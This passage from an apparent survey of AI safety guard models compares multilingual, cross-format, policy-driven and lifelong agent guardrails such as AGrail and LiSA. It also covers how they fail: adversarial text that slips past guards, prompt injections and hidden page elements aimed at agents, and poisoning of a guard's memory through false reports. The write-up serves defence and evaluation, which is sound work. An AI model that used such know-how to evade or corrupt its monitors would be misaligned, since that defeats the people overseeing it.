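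CREST-Large averaged 84.8 over 11 low-resource languages, only 1.6 points below English. It did about as well in French, Italian and Portuguese, which were not in its training data, as in German and Spanish, which were. Bansal and Mishra attribute its weaker result in Icelandic to the language's complex word forms, which XLM-R splits into many fragments.

The best evidence for transfer comes from an experiment with Indic languages. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly higher than the 85.6 of a guard trained on Sindhi. In Assamese, the Hindi guard scored 83.9 and a guard trained on Assamese scored 84.7. Sindhi was a much worse training language for the group as a whole, as the Sindhi guard averaged 78.0 over 15 Indic languages, compared with 85.6 for the Hindi guard.

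There is less evidence that the grouping matters. On Indic languages, a guard trained on Chinese scored 3.6 points below one trained on Hindi, but on East and Southeast Asian languages the Hindi guard was only 0.8 points behind the Chinese one. Training on both languages gave the best average in both groups. The main experiments don't include a guard trained on 13 languages picked at random, so any varied selection might have worked just as well.

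The averages may also hide false alarms. Some of the six benchmarks, such as StrongReject and RedTeam-2k, consist almost entirely of harmful requests, so a guard could score close to 100 on them by flagging everything. CREST-Large scored higher in Thai than in English on RedTeam-2k (88.4 versus 82.8), but lower in Thai on JBB-Behaviors (68.6 versus 78.1), where half the requests are harmless. Flagging everything on JBB-Behaviors would have scored 66.7. It would explain both differences if the guard flags Thai text too readily.

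The non-English versions of the six benchmarks are all machine translations, like CREST's training data, so they are probably easier for CREST than real messages. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set with region-specific labels, CREST-Large scored only 56.8, while DuoGuard, another guard with about half a billion parameters, scored 76.6.

Bansal and Mishra didn't test rival guards on the low-resource languages because most don't officially support them. The comparison was still possible, since a guard can give verdicts in a language it doesn't officially support. CREST's results therefore show that transfer works fairly well on translated text, but not that CREST is better than larger guards in those languages.

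### BabelGuard and OpenGuardrails

CREST applies one definition of harm across many languages, whereas BabelGuard's training data also reflect differences in regulation. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from each document in its original language, and language models then wrote safe and unsafe examples in that language without translation. The resulting dataset, BabelSafe, has 31,000 training and 20,000 test examples in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese, Turkish and Canadian French. It covers far fewer languages than CREST, and nearly all of them have plentiful data.

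The 1.5B version of BabelGuard outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". The 7B version can also take a rule as input and report whether the text breaks it and why. The 7B version is a diffusion language model, which generates several tokens in parallel, making it about 1.5 times as fast as a similar conventional model.

In the table, "direct" requests break a rule openly, while "disguised" ones use official or professional language. The last two columns also refer to disguised requests.

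| Guard | Received the rule | F1, direct | F1, disguised | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard 7B | yes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 97% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | yes | 0.85 | 0.84 | 72% | 0% |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | no | 0.85 | 0.70 | 57% | 5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | no | 0.71 | 0.34 | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | no | 0.61 | 0.08 | 4% | 0% |

BabelGuard has two advantages here. It was trained on examples from the same dataset, and its 7B version received the rule that applied to each case. The only other model that received the rule was gpt-oss-safeguard. PolyGuard-Qwen and Qwen3Guard used their own categories, which may not include a particular country's requirements.

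BabelGuard has a higher F1 than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it wrongly flags 19% of the harmless disguised requests. A service that can accept few false alarms would do better with gpt-oss-safeguard. The labels are also uncertain, since they come from agreement among language models, and human annotators agreed with them only 81.6% of the time on average.

The 7B BabelGuard averaged 0.82 on six multilingual benchmarks built by other teams, compared with 0.77 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 0.71 for gpt-oss-safeguard. These results are better evidence of general skill, though BabelGuard's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen is modest.

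OpenGuardrails claims wider coverage, with support for 119 languages and dialects. Each request can specify which harm categories to check and what threshold to use, so one service can block political content while another allows it. The guard compares the threshold with the probability that its first output token is "unsafe", as a developer can also do with Llama Guard. Developers can choose among existing categories this way, but they can't write new rules.

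Wang and Li report that OpenGuardrails averaged an F1 of 97.3 on RTP-LX, while the next-best guard in their comparison scored 85.0. Oddly, it scored 90.5 in English and about 99 in Arabic, French, Italian and Russian, whereas most guards do at least as well in English as in other languages. Wang and Li don't describe the training data in enough detail to rule out overlap with the test, so the result needs independent confirmation.

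The paper also describes the guard as a 14-billion-parameter model compressed to 3.3 billion. The compression stores each parameter with less precision but removes none, so the guard still has 14 billion parameters in a smaller file.

### UniGuard: several views of the same case

A guard that handles a language well may still miss a known danger when it appears in an unfamiliar format. For example, an attempt to leak customer data can appear as a user's request, a chatbot's reply or a tool call in the middle of an agent's log. UniGuard-0.6B is trained on several such versions, or views, of each case. It is a text guard, unrelated to an earlier multimodal guard of the same name.

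Pham and colleagues used a language model to expand their 1,000 safety cases into 8,482 training texts, about 70% of them agent logs. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard with three losses:

L = L_label + 0.3 · L_match + L_confidence

The label loss rewards the correct verdict on each text. The matching loss pulls together the guard's internal vectors for views of the same case with the same label, and pushes other texts away:

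L_match = −log[exp(z_i · z_p ÷ 0.07) ÷ Σ exp(z_i · z_a ÷ 0.07)]

Here z_i is the vector for one view, z_p is the vector for a matching view, and the sum covers the other texts in the training batch. The loss is small when z_p is much closer to z_i than the vectors for the other texts are.

The confidence loss compares c, the guard's confidence in its verdict on one view, with r, the probability it gives to the correct label on a matching view:

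L_confidence = 0.2 · max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

Suppose the guard is 95% confident that an agent log is unsafe but assigns only 60% probability to the correct label when the same case appears as a prompt. The excess is 0.95 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.30, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. If the guard were underconfident by the same amount, the penalty would be half as large. Pham and colleagues chose this imbalance because a person or another guard can review an uncertain verdict, while a confident mistake goes through without review.

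UniGuard was tested on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains agent logs. In PolicyGuardBench, the guard must judge whether agent logs break a supplied policy, and in DynaBench it must do the same for other interactions. Each cell gives the F1 score, followed by the calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points between the guard's confidence and its accuracy.

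| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 / 35.0 | 8.0 / 37.6 | 70.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 / 38.9 | 59.5 / 32.3 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 45.7 | 75.5 / 19.4 |
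| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |

(The paper gives DynaGuard's size as 8B in the text and 4B in the results.)

On each benchmark, at least one specialist has a higher F1 than UniGuard. AgentDoG was designed for agent logs, and PolicyGuard and DynaGuard for supplied policies. UniGuard is more consistent across benchmarks, but its average F1 of 68.7 is less than three points above AgentDoG's. It is also the best calibrated on all three benchmarks, by a wide margin on ATBench.

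Most of the improvement over Qwen3Guard came from training on the new formats, which raised average F1 from 23.6 to 55.7 with the label loss alone. Adding the matching loss raised it to 69.2. Adding the confidence loss left F1 almost unchanged but cut the average calibration error from 30 points to 8.

Better calibration makes UniGuard more useful as a first check. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold that let the guard decide at least 80% of cases in their development data and passed the rest to a reviewer. On the three benchmarks, UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of cases by itself. When trained without the confidence loss, it decided only 34% to 42%, which would have left reviewers far more work, though its F1 on the cases it decided was higher.

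UniGuard's F1 of 66.4 on ATBench is hard to interpret without its false positive rate. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe logs, a guard that flagged every log would score 66.7. UniGuard's score rose to 75 on the cases where its confidence was high, which suggests it has some ability to tell safe logs from unsafe ones. Its training data also included synthetic agent logs, so ATBench tests it on a new log format rather than a wholly new interface.

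### Images and audio

A guard that reads only text can't judge a harmful request inside a picture or a recording unless other software first extracts the words. Transcription is a simple solution for speech, but misses anything the words don't convey. An image may contain no words, or be harmful only when paired with an innocent-looking question.

A multimodal guard, such as Llama Guard 4, processes the image and the text together, so its verdict can depend on the combination. Usually, an image encoder turns parts of the image into vectors, and the language model processes these alongside the vectors for the words.

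A guard that supports images as well as text doesn't necessarily cover text better. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on text from eight domains, with examples based on the rules of real institutions. Llama Guard 4 had a higher F1 score than the 8B Llama Guard 3 in finance (58.5 vs. 49.6) and code generation (39.0 vs. 13.8), but a much lower one on examples based on the EU's AI Act (5.3 vs. 37.0). The two models differ in more than image support, so this doesn't show that adding images caused the lower score.

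### Can one standard fit every domain?

The Poly-Guard benchmark (unrelated to the PolyGuard-Qwen guard) tests the objection that a single list of harms cannot fit every setting. For example, a privacy violation on social media may differ from one in a personnel department. Kang and colleagues took more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and generated over 100,000 safe and unsafe examples. The table shows F1 scores for some of the stronger guards and Llama Guard 4.

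| Guard | Messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o as a guard | 76.8 | 50.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |

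The best guard varies by domain, but choosing a different one for each wouldn't help much. Granite Guardian 3B averages 76.5 across all 12 domains and subdomains in the full results. Picking the highest-scoring guard for each in hindsight would raise the average only to 79.3.

More seriously, the same guard makes very different kinds of mistakes in different domains. Kang and colleagues describe their data as evenly split between safe and unsafe examples. If so, Granite Guardian's F1 and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless finance examples but nearly half of the harmless messaging ones. A threshold that suits a bank could make the guard unusable on a messaging service.

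Broad coverage also didn't make guards robust. Kang and colleagues added adversarial text to unsafe examples that five leading guards had all caught. The 5B Granite Guardian then missed 93% of them and WildGuard missed 20%, even though Granite Guardian had the higher F1 in most domains before the attack.

### Local rules and policies as input

The same objection applies across societies. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) argue in *UbuntuGuard* that societies differ in what they consider harmful and that a universal standard leaves open who gets to define it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of Poly-Guard's policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, so it doesn't test these differences well. Wang and Li concede that OpenGuardrails needs fine-tuning to fit each region's laws and cultures, and their company sells that service.

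UbuntuGuard uses questions written by 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each question and its context into five to eight local rules for an AI system. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Abdullahi and colleagues machine-translated the rules and conversations into 10 African languages and filtered out poor translations.

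They tested guards in three settings: everything in English, African-language conversations with English rules, and everything in an African language. The scores are F1.

| Model | All English | English rules, African-language conversations | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
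| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The usual reply is that a guard can take its policy as an input, so one model can apply different standards in different places. The English results support this. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, which reason over a supplied policy, scored above 95 on rules written for African settings, while Llama Guard 3, which has fixed categories, scored 50. The test conversations may be easier to classify than real ones, since language models wrote them specifically to follow or break the rules.

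Supplying the policy doesn't solve the language problem. The 20B gpt-oss-safeguard lost 12 points when the conversations were in African languages and another 7 when the rules were too. With both in African languages, the 120B version fell to 52.0. Guard training may have contributed, because the general model that the 120B version is based on scored 64.6 in the same setting. But that model also scored far below its 94.2 in English.

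Most of the models that can follow a supplied policy did better when the rules stayed in English, though DynaGuard was an exception. Poor translation may explain some of the loss with translated rules, since the rules often translated worse than the conversations. Four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, checked 20 translated pairs each, and Abdullahi and colleagues used their judgments to set one quality cutoff for all the languages.

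A policy input also works only if someone has written suitable rules. Zhao and colleagues say that applying a guard to an entirely new regulatory system remains an open problem. In their tests, they gave the guards the relevant rule with each example, whereas a real service would have to supply its whole policy or first find the right rule.

Giving a guard a policy as input also doesn't settle who should define harm. In UbuntuGuard, African experts supplied the questions, but GPT-5 wrote the rules. A guard that applies those rules perfectly could still enforce a standard that people in the region would reject.

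## How can a guardrail for agents learn after deployment?

A lifelong guardrail updates stored rules or checks during use, without retraining its model. Developers want this for agents because the harm an action can do often depends on details that training data couldn't include, such as which files are on a user's computer or who in a company may see which records. UniGuard improved on agent logs through further training, whereas the two lifelong guardrails below, AGrail and LiSA, store what they learn as text in a memory.

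### Harmless actions in the wrong setting

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves a file at its user's request. The command is harmless in itself, but if the destination folder already contains a file with the same name, the move can overwrite it. A guard has to check the folder, because the command alone doesn't show whether such a file exists.

*ToolSafe* (2026) labels individual steps in an agent's work as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and the label also depends on the user's purpose. Generating an image is safe when the user wants a nature video. Generating a video is potentially unsafe when the user wants to pass off a fake conversation between two politicians as real, and posting that video is unsafe.

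Guards trained on chats do badly on agent runs. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that general-purpose language models beat existing guard models on all three of its agent test sets, probably in part because most guards were trained on single prompts or short dialogues. In *BraveGuard* (2026), off-the-shelf guards caught only 20% to 29% of unsafe runs by agents that operate computers, while guards trained on such runs caught 82% to 92%. Training on agent data clearly helps, but it can't provide information about what is in a particular folder.

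### How AGrail builds its checks

AGrail consists of two copies of the same off-the-shelf language model, called the Analyzer and the Executor, and a memory of safety checks. When an agent proposes to move a file, AGrail works as follows:

1. A smaller model rewrites the action in general terms, such as "move a file to another location". AGrail uses this description to find the checks it stored for similar actions.
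2. The Analyzer considers what could go wrong and revises the stored checks. It can add a missing check, merge duplicates, or write a new list if the stored one doesn't fit the action. Here it might add "check whether the destination already has a file with this name".
3. The Executor goes through the list. It deletes checks that it judges redundant, incorrect or likely to block legitimate work. It answers some of the others by reasoning and some by calling a tool. For the file move, the tool writes a short program that looks in the destination folder.
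4. If any check fails, AGrail blocks the action.
5. The Executor saves the revised list for the next time an agent moves a file.

Only the text in memory changes, never the model weights, so a person can read or correct what the guard has learned. The developer also supplies general criteria (confidentiality, integrity and availability of information) and can add rules for a particular task.

Luo and colleagues describe the learning as a search for the memory m that is closest in meaning to an ideal set of checks, Ω*:

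minimise d(φ(m), φ(Ω*))

Here φ turns a set of checks into an embedding, and d is the cosine distance between two embeddings. In real use Ω* is unknown, so AGrail can't calculate this distance. It relies on its two models' judgment and gets no feedback on whether its verdict was right.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the memory improves anyway by filling it with irrelevant and redundant checks and running a single action repeatedly. The memory moved towards the known ideal and settled after about four rounds. This shows that AGrail can clean up a bad list of checks, but not that the list stays good when many different actions keep changing it.

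### AGrail's results

The researchers built Safe-OS, a set of 100 tasks for an agent that operates a Linux computer. The set has 30 attempts at sabotage, 23 prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the agent reads), 20 environment attacks like the file example, and 27 harmless tasks. They also used 80 attacks from AdvWeb, which plants misleading text in web pages, and 100 attacks and 30 harmless cases from EIA, which uses hidden page elements to make an agent leak personal data.

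All figures in the table are percentages. The first six columns give attack success rates. The two EIA columns separate attacks on the agent's choice of page element (grounding) from attacks on its description of the next action (generation).

| Guard | Sabotage | Injection | Environment | AdvWeb | EIA, grounding | EIA, generation | Harmless blocked, Safe-OS | Harmless blocked, EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
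| AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 28 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| AGrail with GPT-4o | 4.0 | 0 | 10 | 8.8 | 8 | 26 | 4.4 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 0 | 14.3 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 28 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 7.7 | 61.9 | 15 | 5 | 42 | 16 | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's introduction swaps two of these figures, giving 3.8% for environment attacks and 5% for sabotage. The table must be right, because one success in 20 environment attacks is 5%, and no whole number of successes in 20 gives 3.8%.

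With Claude, AGrail let no prompt injection succeed on Safe-OS or AdvWeb. If the true success rate were 3.7%, 80 independent attempts would still all fail 5% of the time (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05), so the AdvWeb result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. For the 23 injections in Safe-OS, the same calculation gives about 12%. Claude alone also stopped all 80 AdvWeb attacks, so the AdvWeb result doesn't show that AGrail helped.

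AGrail's clearest benefit is that it blocks far fewer harmless actions. On Safe-OS, Claude alone blocked half of them, while AGrail with Claude blocked 4.4%, or roughly one case. The rate rose to 13%, still only about three cases, when Luo and colleagues also gave the guard the computer's replies to the agent.

The results on EIA are weaker. AGrail with Claude had an average attack success rate of 17%, but it did no better than Claude alone on generation attacks. With GPT-4o, it did worse on those attacks than GPT-4o alone, but blocked fewer harmless actions.

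One of the environment attacks may also be less harmful than labeled. In the published example, the agent is asked to rename a folder to a name another folder already has, which is labeled as overwriting the second folder. On a standard Linux system, the command would move the first folder into the second and overwrite nothing.

### When the memory helps

Two other datasets test whether a guard can enforce written rules. In Mind2Web-SC, a web agent must follow rules such as refusing to rent a car for a user without a driving licence. In EICU-AC, a database agent must restrict access to intensive-care records according to the user's role.

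On Mind2Web-SC, AGrail's F1 score was 94.1 with Claude and 98.4 with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored 99.0 when given one worked example. On EICU-AC, AGrail scored 98.5 with Claude, and Claude alone scored 97.9. A capable model can apply rules about as well without a memory when the rules are already in its input.

On a smaller part of Mind2Web-SC, updating the memory raised Claude's accuracy from 95.6% to 99.1%. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the main results show a rise from 67.9% to 84.1%, but an appendix gives the second figure as 74.1%. The lower figure fits the precision and recall printed beside it, so the gain was probably about 6 points rather than 16. Even that gain is uncertain, because the standard deviation over three runs was 8.6 points.

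A guard that learns during use may also protect its first users less well. With GPT-4o, about seven of the 80 AdvWeb attacks got past AGrail, all within the first 30. The attacks came from four kinds of website, so some of the later ones may have been easier to detect.

These early 2025 results come from models that developers have since replaced. Luo and colleagues also based their Safe-OS attacks on ones that had worked against agents running GPT-4. Judging an agent's actions remains difficult for newer models. In *OSGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to guard a computer-use agent, chose the correct label out of three for 60.2% of individual actions. On a harder subset, taken from runs with added risks, no guard had a macro F1 above 0.48. The work on LiSA includes the most direct retest of AGrail.

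### LiSA: cautious rules from reported mistakes

AGrail changes its memory after each action without feedback on whether its verdict was correct. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses mistakes that people report. It starts with a fixed guard that allows or refuses each action. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the reported mistakes into at most three general rules, and LiSA adds the relevant rules to the guard's input the next day.

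One of these broad rules allows people in confidential jobs to share general or public information, such as conference schedules. A rule like this lets a few reports influence many later decisions, but it can be too general. LiSA therefore groups similar past cases and writes narrower local rules for each group in which some cases should be allowed and others refused. In one such group of cases, it was acceptable to tell others that a friend had attended a public lecture, but not that he had attended a meeting of a fringe group.

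LiSA uses a broad rule only after it has gathered enough evidence. Each rule has a count of supporting reports, s, and contradicting reports, c. From these LiSA calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability:

confidence = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how likely each level of reliability is, given the counts. Its 5% quantile is the value that the true reliability exceeds with 95% probability. With no contradictions, this quantile is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

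| Supporting reports, no contradictions | Observed accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.549 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.61 |

At the default threshold of 0.55, a rule needs five supporting reports if nothing contradicts it, and about seven if there is one contradiction. If no rule applies, the original guard decides alone.

The way LiSA counts a new rule's first reports weakens this protection. It groups all of a day's mistakes together and counts every report whose correct label matches the rule's as support. Suppose people report nine mistakes, of which eight are wrongly refused actions and only one involves sharing a calendar. A new rule that allows calendar sharing would start with eight supporting reports and one contradiction, enough to pass the threshold on its first day. The counts would measure the evidence better if they included only reports about the same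 kind of action.

### LiSA's simulated deployment

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use with cases from three datasets. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ contain decisions about sharing private information, and AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents. The guard judged 50 or 60 cases a day and then received the correct label for each one it got wrong. The researchers tested it on cases it never learned from. In some runs, they reversed 10% or 20% of the reported labels at random.

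The scores are macro F1 on the last day, averaged over the three datasets, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard.

| Method | What it stores | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guard | nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | lists of checks | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
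| LiSA | broad and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

AGrail improved on the fixed guard by four points, and LiSA by more than 14. The comparison probably understates how well AGrail works, because Kim and colleagues adapted it to learn from daily reports and describe only its checklist, not the tools that inspect the agent's surroundings. Those tools would be of little use on these datasets, though, since each case is a written scenario. For the same reason, the result is evidence of how well the guards learn from corrections but doesn't show whether they would catch an overwritten file.

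LiSA's local rules help even when all reports are correct, while its evidence threshold helps mainly when some are wrong. With all reports correct, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the threshold lowered it only to 0.959. With 20% of the labels reversed, removing the threshold lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854. Replacing it with a threshold based on simple accuracy, which treats one supporting report the same as a hundred, gave a score of 0.883.

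The simulation makes learning easier than it would be in deployment, because the guard receives a correction for every mistake. Real users notice at once when a guard blocks their work, but they may never learn that it allowed an agent to leak their data. Most real reports would then be requests for a more permissive guard, and learning from them could make it less safe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed or systematically wrong, but did not test this. Macro F1 also doesn't show how many harmless actions LiSA blocks.

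### Evidence spread over a long task

AGrail and LiSA carry lessons from one task to the next, but a guard can also lose important information within a single task. An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps, and a few that look harmless individually may be dangerous in combination. One guard, MAGE, addresses this by keeping a short running memory of the task so far. But it has to select what to keep before it is clear which details will matter, so it may overwrite an important early one.

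*TRACE* (here a trained guard, not the benchmark of the same name) handles the whole history at once. It has two parts, both built on the same frozen language model:

1. The Compressor processes the history followed by 16 learned placeholder tokens. The model's internal vectors at those 16 positions form a compact summary of the evidence.
2. The Reader processes the full history again, followed by the summary, and gives a probability that the task is unsafe.

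Training TRACE changes only the placeholders, some small add-on weights in the Compressor, and the Reader's final classification layer. Training uses one label per complete history. TRACE does not learn after deployment, so new kinds of danger require retraining.

The table gives accuracy with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model.

| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no summary | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
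| MAGE | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

The lead is large on ASSEBench but about one point on the other two. Removing the summary cut TRACE's accuracy on R-Judge to 47.9%, but this doesn't prove that the summary is essential. Without it, only the last layer of the Reader is trained for the task, and the fully fine-tuned model reached 92.4% with no summary.

The difference between the two guards is clearest on long inputs. On LongSafety, a set of long documents paired with safety questions, TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76% as the text grew to more than 8,000 words, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. The test placed the most relevant paragraphs first, then less relevant ones. That order is especially difficult for a guard that relies on a running memory, because the early evidence has to be retained through thousands of words of less relevant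 text. In real agent logs the evidence may come late, in which case MAGE could do better.

TRACE also has to reprocess the whole history for each new verdict, which takes a lot of computation if it checks every action. Its summary is a set of numbers, so a person can't inspect it as they could AGrail's list of checks.

### Bad checks that stay and good checks that disappear

A wrong check in memory can affect every similar action that follows, whereas a wrong verdict from an ordinary guard affects only one. Luo and colleagues measured a similar effect after moving AGrail's memory from Mind2Web-SC to EICU-AC, a hospital dataset. With GPT-4o, recall on EICU-AC fell from 100% to 89.3%, while precision stayed at 100%. The old checks apparently caused the guard to miss about one violation in nine. With Claude, performance did not change. The test used only 100 cases, so the size of the drop is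 uncertain.

LiSA's performance also depends on the quality of the model that writes its rules. When Kim and colleagues replaced that model with a weaker one, the final score fell from 0.962 to 0.915. They warn that a poor rule can persist and affect many decisions because corrections arrive only occasionally. They did not track how long bad rules lasted.

The opposite failure is losing a valid check. If an agent moves files for weeks without meeting a duplicate name, the Executor might delete the overwrite check as redundant, and the next move could destroy a file. The Analyzer reassesses the risks each time and might restore the check, but this isn't guaranteed. Luo and colleagues don't report how often AGrail deletes a check that it later needs. LiSA is less prone to this problem because it keeps the original reports and rebuilds its local rules from them.

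The contents of a guard's memory can also depend on the order in which it processes cases. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the input, AGrail's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.3 points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 points with Claude. Two offices that install the same guard could therefore get different levels of protection, particularly if the underlying model is weak.

### Corrupted feedback and memory

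Kim and colleagues simulated random errors in feedback, but an attacker's false reports would not be random. LiSA's default threshold is only five consistent reports, which a small group of users could supply. Local rules have no threshold, so one false label in a group of similar cases can create a misleading rule. I expect LiSA to cope much worse with a coordinated campaign than with the 20% random errors in the simulation.

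An attacker might also change the memory without filing a report. AGrail's two models process the agent's actions and may process text from the agent's environment, some of which an attacker can control. If that text led the Analyzer to weaken a check, the weakened check would stay in memory after the task ended. The AGrail experiments measure whether an attack gets past the guard, not whether it leaves a lasting change in memory.

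This gap is common in research on agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences concentrate on injection attacks, with less attention to poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts data that a system later relies on. A developer could reduce the risk by recording where each check came from and requiring a person to approve any change that makes the guard more permissive, but this would slow learning.

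### The cost of extra model calls

AGrail needs at least three model calls for each action: one to rewrite the action, one for the Analyzer and one for the Executor. A 20-step task adds at least 60 calls. The tool that inspects a computer adds more, because one model writes its program and another corrects it. Luo and colleagues compared input tokens rather than time, and found that AGrail used more than GPT-4o alone but fewer than GuardAgent, an earlier guard for agents.

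LiSA does most of its extra work offline. Writing rules takes an average of 427 input and 2,300 output tokens for each reported mistake. If the resulting rule helps with 100 later decisions, that comes to about 4 input and 23 output tokens per decision. The guard must also process the retrieved cases and rules during use, but in the simulation LiSA still gave a better balance of speed and accuracy than using a larger model.

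A developer can reduce model calls by checking only actions that change something. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested such a guard with a fixed checklist rather than a learned one. It added an average of 0.91 model calls per task and at most six. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, the guard wrongly blocked 8.2% of harmless cases with the checklist and 4.3% without it. More checks can mean more false alarms, which is a reason for a lifelong guardrail to remove checks as well as add them.

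The same benchmark includes rules that people had hand-coded as ordinary program code. These needed no model calls and raised no false alarms, but they blocked only three actions, compared with 51 for the checklist version. Once a check such as "does this file already exist?" has proved useful, it could also be written as code, which would prevent a language model from deleting the check later. Avoiding model calls would matter most for robots, where a guard that runs before every action can reduce how often the machine adjusts its movements, as *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) points out.

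## How many examples does a guard need to learn a new attack?

A lifelong guardrail such as LiSA can change its verdicts after a handful of reported mistakes, but most guards learn about a new attack from new training data. Developers who call such learning efficient may mean any of four costs:

- human labels, meaning examples that a person has marked as harmful or harmless
- machine-written training text, which a language model produces from a few examples or instructions
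- trainable parameters, the numbers inside the guard that training changes
- time to update, from the discovery of an attack to a working defence

A guard can have few trainable parameters and still use a large training set. SIREN, for example, has about 250 times fewer trainable parameters than a comparable guard model, but its training set has 236,528 labelled examples.

### Adding experts to MoJE

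MoJE, the n-gram filter, is easy to update because the developer only has to train one more expert classifier on the new attacks and can leave the existing classifiers unchanged. Cornacchia and colleagues tried this with three datasets that MoJE had handled badly.

| Guard | AART attacks caught | AttaQ attacks caught | Unsafe XSTest prompts caught | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
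| MoJE, original four experts | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MoJE with three new experts | 94% | 60% | 47% | 8.6% |
| Llama Guard, no update | 84% | 85% | 78% | 8.6% |

The XSTest percentages are consistent with a test on 55 unsafe and 35 harmless prompts, a fifth of the dataset. If so, there were three new false alarms, and the updated MoJE caught 26 of the 55 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard caught 43 with the same number of false alarms.

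MoJE caught almost none of the requests in AART and AttaQ until it had an expert for each dataset, even though its original training data already included several hundred plain harmful requests. This suggests that the experts learn how a particular dataset is worded rather than what makes a request harmful. The gain was smallest on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe questions are worded similarly. Cornacchia and colleagues concede that their filter has a linguistic limitation here and that a guard built on a language model performs better.

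Llama Guard was fine-tuned on only about 10,500 examples, but its base model had already learned a lot about language from other text. This earlier training probably explains why Llama Guard needed no update, although its fine-tuning data may also have resembled these tests.

A better test of concept learning would add only the AART expert and then measure recall on AttaQ. The experiment added all three experts at once, so it doesn't show whether any one of them helps with a dataset it wasn't built from. The paper also doesn't give the number of examples used to build each new expert.

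### Rapid response: one example and a thousand imitations

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how little a developer needs to see of an attack before blocking it. Their starting point was that published defences often fail within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for jailbreaks that succeed and then quickly block the whole class. Their strongest method has four steps:

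1. The developer finds one successful jailbreak for each attack strategy. The benchmark has six strategies.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters makes 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate the example with other harmful requests.
3. The developer fine-tunes Llama Guard 2 on the example, the imitations and harmless prompts from WildChat.
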